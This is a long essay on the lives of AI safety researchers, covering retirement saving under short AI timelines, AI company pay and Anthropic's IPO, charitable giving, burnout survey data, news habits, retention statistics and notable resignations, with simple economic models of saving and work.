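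Friends and family outside the field can be useful as well as good company. A mother may believe that AI is dangerous and still think her son is mad to drop out of university over it. A former colleague may respect the problem but find the organisations working on it amateurish. Either may be wrong, but both knew the person before they took up this work and can see changes that newer friends can't. Someone who drops these people to save time loses a check on their judgement, which matters in a field where many people share the same assumptions.

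Nobody knows how often any of this happens. A project planned for autumn 2026 under SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, aimed to interview people in the field about their families, partners, old friends and former colleagues. Its organiser had seen the problems mostly in two intense workplaces and thought relationships elsewhere might be mostly fine. Where possible, the interviewers also planned to speak to the relatives and friends, since a researcher may not have been told that they have become hard to talk to.

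## Savings, salaries and sudden wealth

Some of the people most worried about AI have stopped saving for retirement, while others have become rich working at the companies that build it. Either situation can affect their work. A researcher with no savings may spend the last month of a grant thinking about rent, and one with millions in shares has a reason to stay in a job whether or not it helps with alignment.

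### People who have stopped saving

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), still has the 401(k), a tax-favoured American retirement account, that he opened when he worked at Google. In October 2026 he told a podcast that he had not paid into it for a decade. He thought it more than 50% likely that "we don't have a decade" (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*).

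Those are his odds for the next ten years, but he had already stopped saving ten years ago, and people have survived since then. Someone who could have saved $10,000 a year over that time at a 7% return, but didn't, now has about $138,000 less in savings. They also had $100,000 to spend or give away, so the mistake, if it was one, was fairly cheap, though it costs more with every decade that passes normally.

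Daniel Kokotajlo stopped saving for retirement in 2020, when he was 28. He has a good deal of money, much of it from shares, and told Rob Price of Business Insider that he plans to have less each year. According to Price's article, which appears in Chinese in 虎嗅网's *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (2026), Kokotajlo knows many other AI researchers who do the same. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, has also stopped saving for retirement. He finds it hard to picture his money sitting in an account until he is 60, when he expects the world to be so different.

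Other people Price spoke to expect upheaval and want more money because of it. Haroon Choudery, who runs an AI startup, sees the next few years as the last chance to build wealth for his children. The philosopher David Thorstad distrusts dramatic forecasts but has increased his savings because AI makes the future uncertain. To decide what to do with a pension, someone who believes AI will change everything also needs a view on whether money will become useless or more important than ever.

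### Planning for an ordinary future as well

In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it very likely that AGI would destroy everything of value if people built it reasonably soon. He nevertheless advises readers to keep saving most of what they would have otherwise, because an ordinary future could still happen. He thinks being unprepared for that future does harm long before it arrives, because people without savings get anxious when they see problems coming and find it hard to admit they were wrong when the consequences would be so bad. He also wants worried people to stay solvent in case they later get a chance to help.

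Mowshowitz points out that withdrawing retirement savings early is easier than it looks. In the United States, emptying a retirement account early costs 10% of the money, plus the tax due, and takes about a week. After a few years, the tax advantages can outweigh the penalty. Someone who saves and later sees a catastrophe coming can still withdraw and use most of the money, provided they have more than a week's warning and there is something worth buying.

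Mowshowitz also advises against the opposite bet, borrowing, except for a mortgage. A loan due in 2033 gives a borrower more to spend overall only if they never repay it. If they plan to repay it if the world still exists, they have to start preparing now, so they gain very little.

He compares today's worriers with the staff of the RAND Corporation, who planned American nuclear strategy during the Cold War and famously paid nothing into their retirement accounts because they did not expect to live long enough to use them. He thinks this was perhaps not so crazy, given how close the world came to nuclear war. If the story is true, some of them grew old without the money. But the story is weak evidence about how likely nuclear war was, because nobody would be around to tell it if the staff had been right.

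The question came up again on LessWrong in November 2026, when Annapurna (2026) asked in *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* whether shorter timelines had led people to stop saving, work less or hurry through the things they wanted to do before they died. Only two people replied, and neither had done any of these. One argued that someone who fears AI will create a permanent underclass should try to stay out of it, which is no reason to save less. The other was trying to be more careful with money, and argued that even someone who sees an 80% chance of dying within two years should prepare for the 20% chance that they survive, since they would then have the rest of their life to pay for.

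### How much to save when the future is in doubt

The 20% argument is a good reason to save something, but it doesn't settle how much. A small model does, under some strong assumptions.

Suppose a person has a fixed sum of money to last two equally long periods, now and later. They save a share *s* and spend the rest now. Let *q* be the probability that the savings will matter, meaning that the person is alive and money still buys things they want. Suppose also that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of spending, so that doubling what someone spends adds the same amount whether they are rich or poor. The person then chooses *s* to make

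ln(1 − *s*) + *q* ln(*s*)

as large as possible. Saving slightly more costs 1/(1 − *s*) in satisfaction now and adds *q*/*s* later, on average. At the best share these are equal, which gives

*s* = *q*/(1 + *q*).

| Probability that savings will matter (*q*) | Share to save | Compared with someone who is certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 47% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 33% |
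| 0.05 | 5% | 10% |

The last column is more useful. Retirement is usually shorter than a working life, so hardly anyone needs to save half of what they earn, but readers can apply the percentage to whatever they would normally save.

The second row bears on whether to invest in a pension. That question had reached a national newspaper by September 2026, in the headline of The Irish Times column *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). On this model, a 10% risk hardly changes the answer. Soares's odds put *q* below 0.5, which would cut normal saving by at least a third. Even an 80% chance of death, the LessWrong user's example, leaves a third of normal saving in place.

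The share never reaches zero because the model makes poverty extremely bad. As savings approach zero, the value of one more dollar later, *q*/*s*, grows without limit and eventually exceeds the value of spending that dollar now, however small *q* is.

But this depends on the savings being the only money the person will have later, which is rarely true. If they will also receive a state pension or other income worth a fraction *y* of what they have now, the best share to save becomes (*q* − *y*)/(1 + *q*), and they should save nothing if *q* is no greater than *y*. Someone with *q* at 0.2 and a pension worth a fifth of their present income can stop saving. Soares has his old account and could presumably earn more if he turned out to be wrong, so his decision may be reasonable even on this model. Kokotajlo's is easier to defend, because anyone living off a lump sum has less each year and the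 forecast only affects how fast they should spend it.

The model also leaves out investment returns. If satisfaction is logarithmic and the person has no other later income, this doesn't change the best share to save, because a return raises later satisfaction by the same amount whatever that share is.

Choosing *q* is harder than the algebra. It is the chance that a person survives and money is still useful to them. *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* says money might become less useful because goods could become so abundant that people run short of time instead, as billionaires already do, and because governments might restrict what wealth can buy. Someone who thinks survival is 50% likely, and that money would matter in half of the futures they survive, has a *q* of 0.25 and should save 20%. *By default capital will matter more than ever* states the opposite view in its title. A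 commenter on that post would mostly ignore the scenarios in which everyone dies soon unless those scenarios make up most of the probability. This approach roughly matches the table.

All of this concerns money that will be spent decades from now. For money that a person may need next winter, *q* is close to 1 on almost any forecast. A researcher whose contract ends in March needs a few months' living costs in reserve, whatever they believe about 2040. The reserve also protects their work, since large bills seem to make people with little money think less clearly.

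### What AI companies pay

The largest AI companies pay so much that money can influence even people who joined for the mission. Fore reports in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (2026) that Anthropic offers staff software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000. Shares can be worth far more than salary. Intelligibberish's *The AI Talent War* (2026) puts OpenAI's stock awards at an average of $1.5 million per employee in 2025. In *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* (2026), Sanders and Schneier cite a report that Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years, and argue that such sums may lead experts on modest salaries to reconsider their careers.

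Good figures for non-profit salaries are hard to find. EA Crux Project's *AI Talent Market Dynamics*, a wiki page, estimates that safety organisations pay 30 to 60% less than jobs making AI more capable. Cutting Anthropic's base salaries by that much leaves roughly $130,000 to $280,000. Most people could live comfortably on this, though less comfortably with two children in San Francisco. Most of the pay gap comes from company shares. One year of OpenAI's average stock award is worth more than five times the top of that salary range.

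A researcher who moves to a company for the money may still work on alignment, since the companies have alignment teams. Their work after a few years is less certain. Mowshowitz thinks that people who go into AI to help end up, by default, working mostly on making the systems more capable. Benn Stancil, who writes about the technology industry, observes that people at AI labs explain their jobs by talking about the team and the cause, and mention the money only in passing. He thinks that in earlier booms the money was already becoming the main attraction. Researchers would find it hard to notice this change in themselves, because the job and the salary are the same whatever their main motive is.

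Anthropic's leaders are reportedly worried about it too. Fore writes that the company asks candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate admitted they would not be happy. But a question like this is a poor filter when the right answer is obvious and some candidates spend more than $4,000 on coaching.

### Naming a price for leaving

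In June 2026 Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, challenged people to name the amount of wealth at which they would leave, a question that is harder to answer insincerely.

A number is useful mainly if people choose it early. Someone with $2 million can easily think of reasons to wait for $5 million, such as a house near the office, school fees or a bigger donation, and each will seem sensible at the time. If they wrote down $2 million when they joined, they at least have to explain to themselves what changed.

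The savings model helps explain why the number is hard to find. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, going from $2 million to $20 million adds as much as going from $200,000 to $2 million, so more money never stops mattering. But a fixed amount matters less the more someone already has. A stock award of $1.5 million quadruples the wealth of someone who has $500,000, but adds less than 4% to the wealth of someone who has $40 million. In the model, it adds about 38 times as much satisfaction for the first person. Someone with $40 million who stays for another year's shares therefore gets very little for that year, at least for their own use.

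They may have better reasons to stay. Some alignment research needs access to models that only the companies have, and a person doing it well could reasonably answer that no amount of money would make them leave. Ngo's challenge helps people find out whether money is keeping them in a job, but not whether the job does any good.

### The Anthropic listing

The question became much less hypothetical for several thousand people on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading. Compton (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* that the company's roughly 5,300 employees held a combined $232 billion in equity. The average is about $44 million each. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* that at least 400 early hires would have $100 million or more, so a typical recent hire probably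 has much less than the average.

Most employees who became wealthy through the IPO can't spend the money yet. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that most holders have to wait up to 180 days, and that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring. *IPO暴富之后，ANT员工居然不花钱？* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that those who qualified could sell at most 10% on the first day, and that most ordinary employees have to arrange their sales in advance and then wait 60 days.

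Meanwhile the share price moves, closing at $97.17 on the first day and $88.91 on the second. Someone whose stock was worth $40 million at the $83 offer price lost about $4 million on paper that Friday, or around ten years' base salary, and could do almost nothing about it. Wealth advisers describe employees who have great confidence in the company but fear the swings and want cash as soon as possible. Paul Graham found that raising money took over his idle thoughts even when it went well. A fortune that changes by the minute and that its owner can't spend might easily do the same to a researcher, even without financial hardship.

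*Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth* (Kanchwala, 2026) relays a New York Times report that many Anthropic employees are putting family homes, furniture and help for relatives ahead of luxury cars, and that some are considering gifts worth millions. OpenAI staff had sold shares earlier, and a former employee there said the luxury that colleagues mentioned most was an espresso machine.

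It is too early to know how many will leave, because people waiting to sell shares have a reason to wait until spring to decide. Palazzolo raised the question on the day of the listing in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* One researcher, Jacob Coxon, had already quit in September, writing that the developers of AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity this decade. Soares had advised him to consider organising his coworkers instead, but later said he was glad Coxon had ignored him.

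The listing has also strained old loyalties. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. Someone who cares about both now also has to worry about friends who think the money has compromised them.

### What the money could do for safety work

The best reply to this suspicion is that rich employees can pay for a lot of safety research. Canelakes reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its share donation programme. The company matches longer-serving employees' share pledges three to one and newer employees' pledges one to one. TechCrunch estimated the pledges at about $23 billion and the company's matching shares at about $53 billion. The total is around nine times what Coefficient Giving has directed to all its causes since 2014, which *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a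 charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) puts at about $8 billion.

The amount a single employee could donate can look overwhelming. Suppose an engineer receives $1.5 million a year in shares, gives away half and gets a one-for-one match. Ignoring tax, the donation and match total $1.5 million a year, enough to pay seven researchers $200,000 each. If the engineer left to do alignment research at a non-profit, they would have to be as useful as all seven to make up for the lost donations.

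The engineer first has to give the money away. The company's own filing describes the seven founders' separate promise to donate 80% of their shares as a "voluntary, revocable" expression of intent. Rich donors have a mixed record. In Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, David Callahan, who edits Inside Philanthropy, said that many of the very rich give little early on, partly because they are busy. He expected Anthropic's people to follow through eventually, which may be too late for someone with short timelines.

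There also have to be seven good researchers to hire. Only about 1,000 people work on alignment and control, so some of any extra money will raise salaries or move people between organisations. Kumar Garg, who runs a non-profit that matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that spending philanthropic money is hard and "not an automatic step". Much of the money will go elsewhere, including to global health, animal welfare and political campaigns.

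Some safety groups won't take the money. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, refuses donations from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Transformer expects the gifts to favour groups whose work makes Anthropic look responsible over harsher critics such as PauseAI and Soares's own MIRI. If the engineer's day job speeds up the arrival of dangerous AI, the donation has to make up for that too, and nobody knows how to calculate how much that would take. The reply is therefore strongest for someone whose work at the company does good, or at least no harm, and who has given money away before.

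The expected surge in donations also changes what people with ordinary incomes should do with their savings. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, reasoned that if charities will soon have far more money, a dollar is worth more to them now. Most Anthropic shares are locked until spring, so that argument still applies for a few more months. One AI safety researcher gave away $129,000 in 2025, more than he earned that year, mainly to politicians who support AI safety. But anyone who leaves a job because new donors have promised to fund their project should keep enough savings to pay the rent if the promise fails. When the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, it hurt non-profits that had relied on grants from its foundation.

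Wealth can also free up time. A wealthy person can hire cleaners and nannies at almost any price, and can fund their own research if nobody else will. Someone who sells shares for $3 million after tax and lives on $120,000 a year can work on whatever they like for 25 years, even if the money earns nothing. The money would last until 2051, well past Ord's median date for transformative AI.

But they have to leave, or at least cut their hours, to get the benefit. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked on OpenAI's coding tool Codex, ended his paternity leave early to help launch it. He worked until eleven or midnight most nights for seven weeks. The night before the launch, he worked until four in the morning and was back at eight.

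## Worry, burnout and leaving the field

Worry about AI distracts some people in the field from their work, and money that frees up their time can't make them stop thinking about it. Someone who reads about a new model at breakfast and is too alarmed to concentrate until lunch has lost a morning's work, even though they never stopped thinking about the problem.

### How common the strain is

The best figures come from a 2026 survey by Spencer Greenberg's team. It covered people working on AI safety, other catastrophic risks, animal welfare and similar causes. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that between 60 and 110 people answered, depending on the question. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had spent less than ten years in their field. The median respondent ticked six psychological difficulties on a list. Few seemed to have an anxiety disorder or major depression.

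These numbers are probably too high for the field as a whole, because people chose whether to respond. Clearer Thinking advertised the survey as being about the psychological challenges of such work, so people who had none had little reason to take part. The last column of the table estimates the share in the whole field by assuming that people with a given difficulty were twice as likely to respond as people without it, though the factor of two is a guess.

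| Difficulty | Share of respondents | Share in the field, if they were twice as likely to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble switching off after work | 68% | 52% |
| Imposter syndrome (secretly fearing one isn't good enough) | 60% | 43% |
| Burnout | 59% | 42% |
| Guilt | 56% | 39% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% | 37% |
| At least moderately less effective at work | 52% | 35% |
| Has considered cutting back or leaving | 45% | 29% |
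| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 17% |

Even the lower figures would mean that about a third of the field works noticeably less well because of the strain. But the sample is so small that chance alone could move a figure near 50% by about ten points either way, and nobody has published separate results for AI safety. Burnout usually means lasting exhaustion and loss of motivation caused by work, but Greenberg's figure includes any experience of burnout, from low motivation to being too stressed to function.

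The results look less unusual next to those for academics. In a survey of 7,600 postdocs by the journal *Nature*, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. Respondents to both surveys chose whether to answer, so neither figure is precise, but there is no sign that people working on catastrophic risks are closer to quitting than postdocs. They may even have fewer clinical disorders than PhD students. In a pooled analysis of studies of PhD students, 24% had clinically significant symptoms of depression and 17% had clinically significant symptoms of anxiety.

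Exhaustion among AI safety researchers may come from the working conditions their field shares with other competitive jobs for clever young people, rather than from a belief that the fate of the world is at stake. One objection is that AI safety has more money than academia, so similar levels of distress suggest that the subject itself adds a burden. Zsolt Kelly Bene doubts that the conditions are so different. Much of the field lives on fellowships of three to five months or less and then has to apply again, whereas postdocs usually have funding for a year or more at a time. If short-term funding is the main cause of the distress, a two-year contract might help researchers sleep better than any advice about fear would.

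### From alarm to collapse

Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours also spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risk. Their accounts and the survey suggest how concern about AI can lead to months of lost work.

Many people feel a high at first because they have learned something that seems important and that few others take seriously, and they have found a community and a purpose. But their alarm doesn't subside. Greenberg describes this state as the body preparing for drastic action, which is useful for escaping a fire but harmful over months, and can even upset digestion.

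Someone in this state checks the news and social media to monitor the danger, often when they are supposed to be resting, and ends up more tense. Rest also makes them feel guilty. One respondent wrote that because the need is effectively unlimited, "'I did enough today' almost never arrives".

People who rest poorly work more slowly the next day, and the obvious way to catch up is to work longer. Rodriguez admitted that she pushed herself partly for impact and partly because she wanted her manager and others to admire how hard she worked. Eventually people who work this way can't keep going. Another respondent described swinging between frantic work and being "deeply burnt out and procrastinating". People then feel guilty about the lost weeks too, which gives them a reason to sprint again as soon as they recover.

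The munitions figures show how little such a sprint can achieve. They put the output of a 60-hour week at 55.7 full-rate hours. Someone who works 60 hours a week for ten weeks and then does nothing for three therefore produces 557 hours of output in 13 weeks, slightly less than the 559 produced by someone who works a steady 43 hours a week. If the collapse lasts six weeks instead of three, the sprinter's average output falls to about 35 hours a week. The sprint may still be worthwhile if a real deadline falls in week ten and little depends on the weeks after it.

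The evidence for this cycle is thin. Therapists see only the people who seek help, and a single survey can't show which problem came first. Exhausted people may read the news because they are too tired to do anything else, in which case reading less would not cure the exhaustion. People may also burn out without working long hours. A programme manager who has worked closely with people across AI safety suspects that burnout is common even among those who don't work the longest hours, because the moral stakes make it hard to stop. One participant in a Bay Area residency in the summer of 2026 burned out quickly and went back to a more conventional career. They already had trouble separating work from private life, and at the residency they heard about AI over lunch, at home and at parties.

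Fear and guilt also motivate people to work, so people are reluctant to give them up. Greenberg concedes that harsh self-criticism often works for high achievers, but he thinks it does them a lot of harm and can lead to burnout. He suggests trying other sources of motivation, such as curiosity or working with a friend, on small tasks where failure would not matter much.

Weighing the evidence for a frightening thought, a standard exercise in therapy, does little for someone who has spent years weighing the evidence on AI and still thinks the danger is real. Greenberg prefers a question from the psychologist David Burns, who asks patients to imagine a dial that controls how much fear they feel and to say where they would set it. The question works because it separates how bad the danger is from how much fear would help. Rodriguez had been inclined to think that great fear was accurate, but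 when she imagined the dial, she knew at once that she would turn it far down, though not to zero.

### Why checking the news doesn't reduce fear

Reading a lot of bad news about AI doesn't always help a person get used to it, even though facing a fear usually weakens it. Greenberg explains why with the example of a friend who flies regularly and is still terrified of flying. Before each trip the friend checks the weather constantly, and if the forecast is less than perfect he cancels or travels some other way. He therefore learns from each safe landing only that flying is safe when he has checked the weather obsessively and found it perfect.

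Someone who checks AI news every half hour may learn a similar rule. When they feel uneasy, they look at their phone, find no catastrophe and feel better for a few minutes. They come to believe they were all right because they looked, so they look again the next time they feel uneasy.

The comparison with flying is flawed because flying is safe and advanced AI may not be. Rodriguez answers that following every update doesn't make anyone safer. This is true for most readers on most days, but not for a policy adviser on the day a government publishes a draft law.

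Greenberg guesses that at least 97% of the time, a person who checks a worrying story learns of no new danger and is only reminded of an old one. That could be true even in a busy week. Suppose four things happen in a week that a researcher needs to know about. If she checks 20 times a day, she checks 140 times that week and learns nothing she needs from at least 136 of those checks, or 97%. If she checks once every evening instead, she learns the same four things about half a day later. The 133 extra checks, at two minutes each, take nearly four and a half hours a week, plus the time she needs to get back to work after each one. That is a lot of time to spend on learning things half a day earlier, unless she would use the extra notice.

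Greenberg gets his general news from a service that sends him one story a day, and on many days he doesn't think even that story is worth reading. He accepts that people who work on AI need more, but thinks they should choose a few sources they trust, decide when to read them, and ignore the rest. He compares this to keeping every task on a single list, which lets people stop worrying that they have forgotten something. Similarly, a researcher who trusts her sources to cover anything important can leave her phone in another room.

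Willpower alone may not be enough, because scrolling meets a need. Greenberg advises replacing scrolling with something that meets the same need and that the person will be glad they did, such as walking the dog or phoning a friend. People often choose useful work instead, which leaves them as tired as before. The advice is sensible, but it is based on Greenberg's own habits and his reading of the psychology. He cites no trial in which AI researchers who cut down on news became calmer or did better work.

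### How many people leave

Nearly half of the survey's respondents had considered leaving or cutting back, but many people who consider leaving a job stay. Most data on people who leave come from EA as a whole. Members often call leaving "value drift", a gradual change in what a person cares about that takes them away from earlier commitments.

The best-known count is Joey Savoie's *Empirical data on value drift* (2018). It covers 38 people from his first year in the movement who had called themselves effective altruists for at least six months and had acted on it. Savoie sorted them by whether their commitment was roughly equivalent to giving away 50% or 10% of their income. Five years later, nine of the 16 people in the 50% group and eight of the 22 in the 10% group were still at about the same level. Most of the people he talked to had once been very confident that they would stay altruistic.

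Savoie left out people he had lost touch with, who had probably drifted more than the rest. But his count also makes the loss sound worse than it was. Benjamin Todd reviewed this and five other estimates in *More empirical data on value drift* (2020), and inferred from Savoie's comments that only about two of the 16 had dropped out completely, while another five had cut back to about the 10% level. The groups were also so small that the apparent difference between them could be due to chance.

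Todd and his colleagues made their own count by checking which of 69 people who attended a retreat in 2014 were still involved six years later. Peter Hurford's *EA Survey 2018 Series* (2019) compared the number of people who had answered earlier surveys with the number of 2018 respondents who said they had joined by the time of those surveys. Ben West, in *Some 2021 CEA retention statistics* (2021), followed 129 people who had said they worked for EA organisations when they attended a conference in 2020.

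| Estimate | Starting group | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savoie, more committed | 16 | 5 years | 44% had cut back or left |
| Savoie, less committed | 22 | 5 years | 64% had cut back or left |
| Todd, everyone at the retreat | 69 | 6 years | 14% had left |
| Todd, speakers at the retreat | 24 | 6 years | 4% had left |
| Hurford, survey respondents | About 1,500 | 4 years | About 40% were missing |
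| West, staff of EA organisations | 129 | About 1 year | About 5% had left |

The estimates vary so much partly because they count different things. The people missing from Hurford's data may only have lost interest in the survey. When he matched respondents by email address instead, only about 16% reappeared, but many people change their address or don't give one. West's software found only 70% of the staff in later records, and he had to look up the rest by hand. He calculated that he would need a sample of 185 people, more than he had, to detect a rise in yearly departures from 5% to 10%.

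Todd concluded that about 10% of the most engaged members would leave or cut back over five years, compared with 40% of people who had pledged to donate but were otherwise not very involved. He expected the rate to fall the longer someone stayed. Todd noted in 2020 that EA had not yet been through a major scandal, and these estimates predate the collapse of FTX in 2022. Most members were also under 35, so the estimates provide little evidence about how many people leave once they have mortgages and children.

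Anyone planning to train now and contribute later should account for the chance of dropping out. Under Kokotajlo's forecast, a year of work by an experienced official ten years from now is worth 2.4 times as much as a graduate's year now, before allowing for the growth of the field. This figure assumes that the graduate is still committed by then. Todd's rates for the most engaged members imply about an 84% chance of that, which lowers the figure to 2.0. For the least involved group, the chance is around 45%, which makes training first worth hardly more than contributing now.

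MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, surveyed its former participants. In 2024, 78% of the 72 who replied were working on alignment or control, though more than a third of those were doing so independently. Because only 46% replied, the share among all former participants could be anywhere from 36% to 90%.

### What draws them away

Savoie found no single cause, but changes such as starting a first job, moving to a new city, marrying or having children played a large part for many people. Hurford also guessed that most reasons were ordinary, like getting busier or moving to a new town. He had himself drifted out of the atheist movement after losing interest.

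For *Retention in EA* (2021), West interviewed about 20 people who knew a lot about why committed members leave. Eleven mentioned people who couldn't find a way to contribute, and nine mentioned a poor cultural fit, disagreements about causes or personal conflict. Seven mentioned major life events that led people to take a break and never return, and five mentioned burnout or mental health. These accounts were mostly second-hand, and several interviewees said people rarely left for just one reason. Still, life events came up less often than two problems the movement could address. For *Value drift in the effective altruism movement* (2019), Jurczyk interviewed 18 members directly. Most reported no significant drift, and those who did report it often blamed losing touch with the community, competing values or burnout.

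The term "value drift" can mislead. A commenter on Savoie's post pointed out that someone who moves to a town with no other members may do less because it has become harder, not because they care less. She had recently had a baby and found that people who had known her for years assumed she no longer wanted to make a difference. Nobody asked the baby's father whether he planned to stay at home. She worried that such assumptions could come true, since news of jobs and projects often travels by word of mouth. If friends stop telling a new mother about openings, she will contribute less, and they will conclude that the baby changed her values.

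### Two departures in 2026

Mrinank Sharma led the safeguards research team at Anthropic until 9 February 2026. *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) reproduces his resignation letter in full. He had come to San Francisco two years earlier, after his PhD, and felt he had achieved what he wanted to at the company. He wrote that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, including AI, and that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organisation, "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". The letter does not mention family, money, illness or exhaustion.

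Sharma hoped to study poetry, write about the state of the world, and do more coaching and community work. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost*, he also wanted to become "invisible". By his own account, he left because he wanted a different vocation and felt that staying would compromise his integrity, not because of everyday life, though people often leave private reasons out of a public letter. A retention survey would probably count him as lost to alignment research. He would presumably reject the term value drift, since he thought he was following his values more closely.

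Gordon Worley's departure is harder to classify. In *Giving Up on Saving the World*, published on 15 November 2026, Worley writes that he decided in 2001, at 19, to devote his life to protecting the world from superintelligence, after online conversations about AI. He gave up 25 years later. In between, he left a maths PhD, joined a start-up and got married. After the start-up and the marriage failed, he moved to a shared house of rationalists in Berkeley. He earned his living at another start-up and worked on AI safety at night and at weekends. By 2020 he was more interested in philosophy than in the technical work, and he spent the following years on a book he finished in 2026.

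Worley had his fourth concussion in July and had still not fully recovered by November. He had also taken on a bigger role at work, and the two left him little time for anything else.

Worley also says he stopped because he now expects superintelligence soon and thinks the most useful work is in policy and politics, which he has long avoided. He also no longer believes that one person is likely to save the world, and points out that many people working together repaired the ozone layer and prevented nuclear war. He still writes to his representatives and argues for AI safety online, but says he has given up "on saving the world on my own". The concussion and the job help explain why he stopped this year, but changes in the work and in how he sees himself seem to explain more of the decision.

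Rodriguez came to a similar view without leaving. She traced some of her guilt to a feeling that she might be one of the few people who could make the difference, and decided it was more accurate to think she had a part to play, but not an enormous one. People can give up that feeling without doing less. One reader told Worley that if nothing he did mattered, giving up wouldn't matter either, so he might as well keep taking steps in the right direction.

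Other well-known resignations were also about the companies. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over the danger of AI after four months, two months before he would have received any shares, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he complained that safety had taken second place to products. But famous resignations are a biased sample of departures, because researchers who leave for private reasons, such as a parent's illness, don't usually announce it to a large audience. Sharma's post reached about a million views in two days and Coxon's passed 100 million, according to Fortune (2026).

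### Paying to keep people

The AI safety field spends heavily on recruitment. Training programmes expected to offer more than 2,000 research fellowships in 2026, although one estimate put the full-time staff of AI safety organisations at about 1,100 the year before. Organisations can take credit for thirty people completing a course much more easily than for one person staying five years because they had a decent manager.

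In August 2026, a member of the field argued that funders willing to pay a lot for new people should pay as readily to keep existing ones well and productive. Mental health problems reduced the field's output by 6 to 7%, according to an AI model's rough estimate, with a plausible range of 3 to 13%. If about 1,000 people work on alignment and control, recovering one percentage point of output would be like adding ten researchers. At $200,000 a year each, that would justify spending up to $2 million a year.

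Short timelines strengthen this argument. Suppose a recruit needs a year of training before contributing anything. If three years remain, persuading an experienced researcher to stay gains three years of work, while hiring a recruit gains two. If twenty years remain, the figures are twenty and nineteen, so the difference hardly matters. The experienced researcher will also be better at the job at first, though a recruit may bring in other people.

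It is less clear what the money should buy. Among survey respondents who had tried each option, the share naming it as most helpful was highest for therapy, medication and talking to friends or family. Rethink Wellbeing, which runs free group courses based on cognitive behavioural therapy, says these may add four to eight productive hours a week, but it has an interest in showing that they work. There may already be enough therapists. A directory for the EA community lists 80 providers, and one coach with almost five years' experience has had only about a dozen enquiries from the community outside conferences. Longer contracts and better managers might help more, particularly if insecure jobs cause much of the strain.

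Funders also can't remove all the worry without weakening the motivation that brought people into the field. The belief that the stakes are enormous makes some people anxious, but it also persuades them to change careers and work hard. Some of the survey's respondents said their anxiety had fallen once they started working on the problem, so keeping them in the field might be good for them too.

Keeping a researcher in the field is not always beneficial, however. Someone badly suited to research may do more good elsewhere, and a junior researcher who leaves may be easy to replace. MATS has recently accepted 4 to 7% of applicants, and in earlier rounds its co-director thought many of those it rejected were already capable researchers. The case for spending money on retention is much stronger for a senior researcher with an unusual approach, because there may be no applicant who could take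 over the work.

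## The case for keeping an ordinary life during an emergency

Many people who overwork on AI safety say they have put parts of their lives on hold because AI is an emergency. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, Anna Salamon (2022) agrees that AI may well kill everyone, though it also may well not, and asks what kind of emergency this is. She joined the field in 2008, when it had the equivalent of about five full-time workers, and worked very hard from 2012 to 2020 on CFAR, the organisation behind the Hamming workshops (*What's going on at CFAR?*, 2025). By 2022 she suspected that most people burning themselves out over AI could help at least as much by living more normally.

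### How long it lasts and whether anyone knows what to do

People can get more done for a while by skipping sleep, meals and exercise, running up credit card debt or calling in favours from friends. Salamon calls this borrowing from the future. Staying up all night may be right for someone who has five hours to deal with a problem, but someone who has a year should sleep.

It also matters how well people know what would fix the problem. A parent whose family will lose its home unless it pays the mortgage knows exactly what is needed, and may be right to work long hours at a job so dull that it leaves them unable to think. If nobody knows what would help, nobody knows which abilities will be useful either. Salamon thinks people in that position should hold on to their general abilities, which they build mostly through what they do when they feel free, such as reading widely, learning crafts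 and making friends.

A simple model combines the two considerations. Suppose, using invented figures, that an extra hour on someone's current project is worth 1 unit if the project helps and nothing otherwise. An hour spent building general abilities is worth 0.1 units for each year that remains, whichever project turns out to matter. With ten years left, an hour of general learning is worth 1 unit, so extra work on the project is at best equally valuable. With three years left, general learning is worth 0.3 units, and extra work is better if the project has more than a 30% chance of helping. With one year left, that threshold falls to 10%.

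Salamon didn't draw a table, but her two questions produce one, with a sensible way of living in each cell.

| How long the emergency lasts | People know what would help | People don't know what would help |
|---|---|---|
| Days to months | Suspend most of ordinary life, work long hours and stop on a set date | Put off chores and trips, but keep sleeping and talking to friends, and spend the time working out what would help |
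| Years | Work hard at a steady pace, with normal sleep, exercise and family life, and save long hours for real deadlines | Live mostly as usual, keep hobbies and friendships, learn widely and try several kinds of project |

The top right cell is the least comfortable case, because the deadline is close and working faster may achieve nothing. One commenter compared it to a software project whose programmers misunderstand what they are building. They can keep adding rules for individual sums, such as 5 + 8 = 13, without ever producing a calculator.

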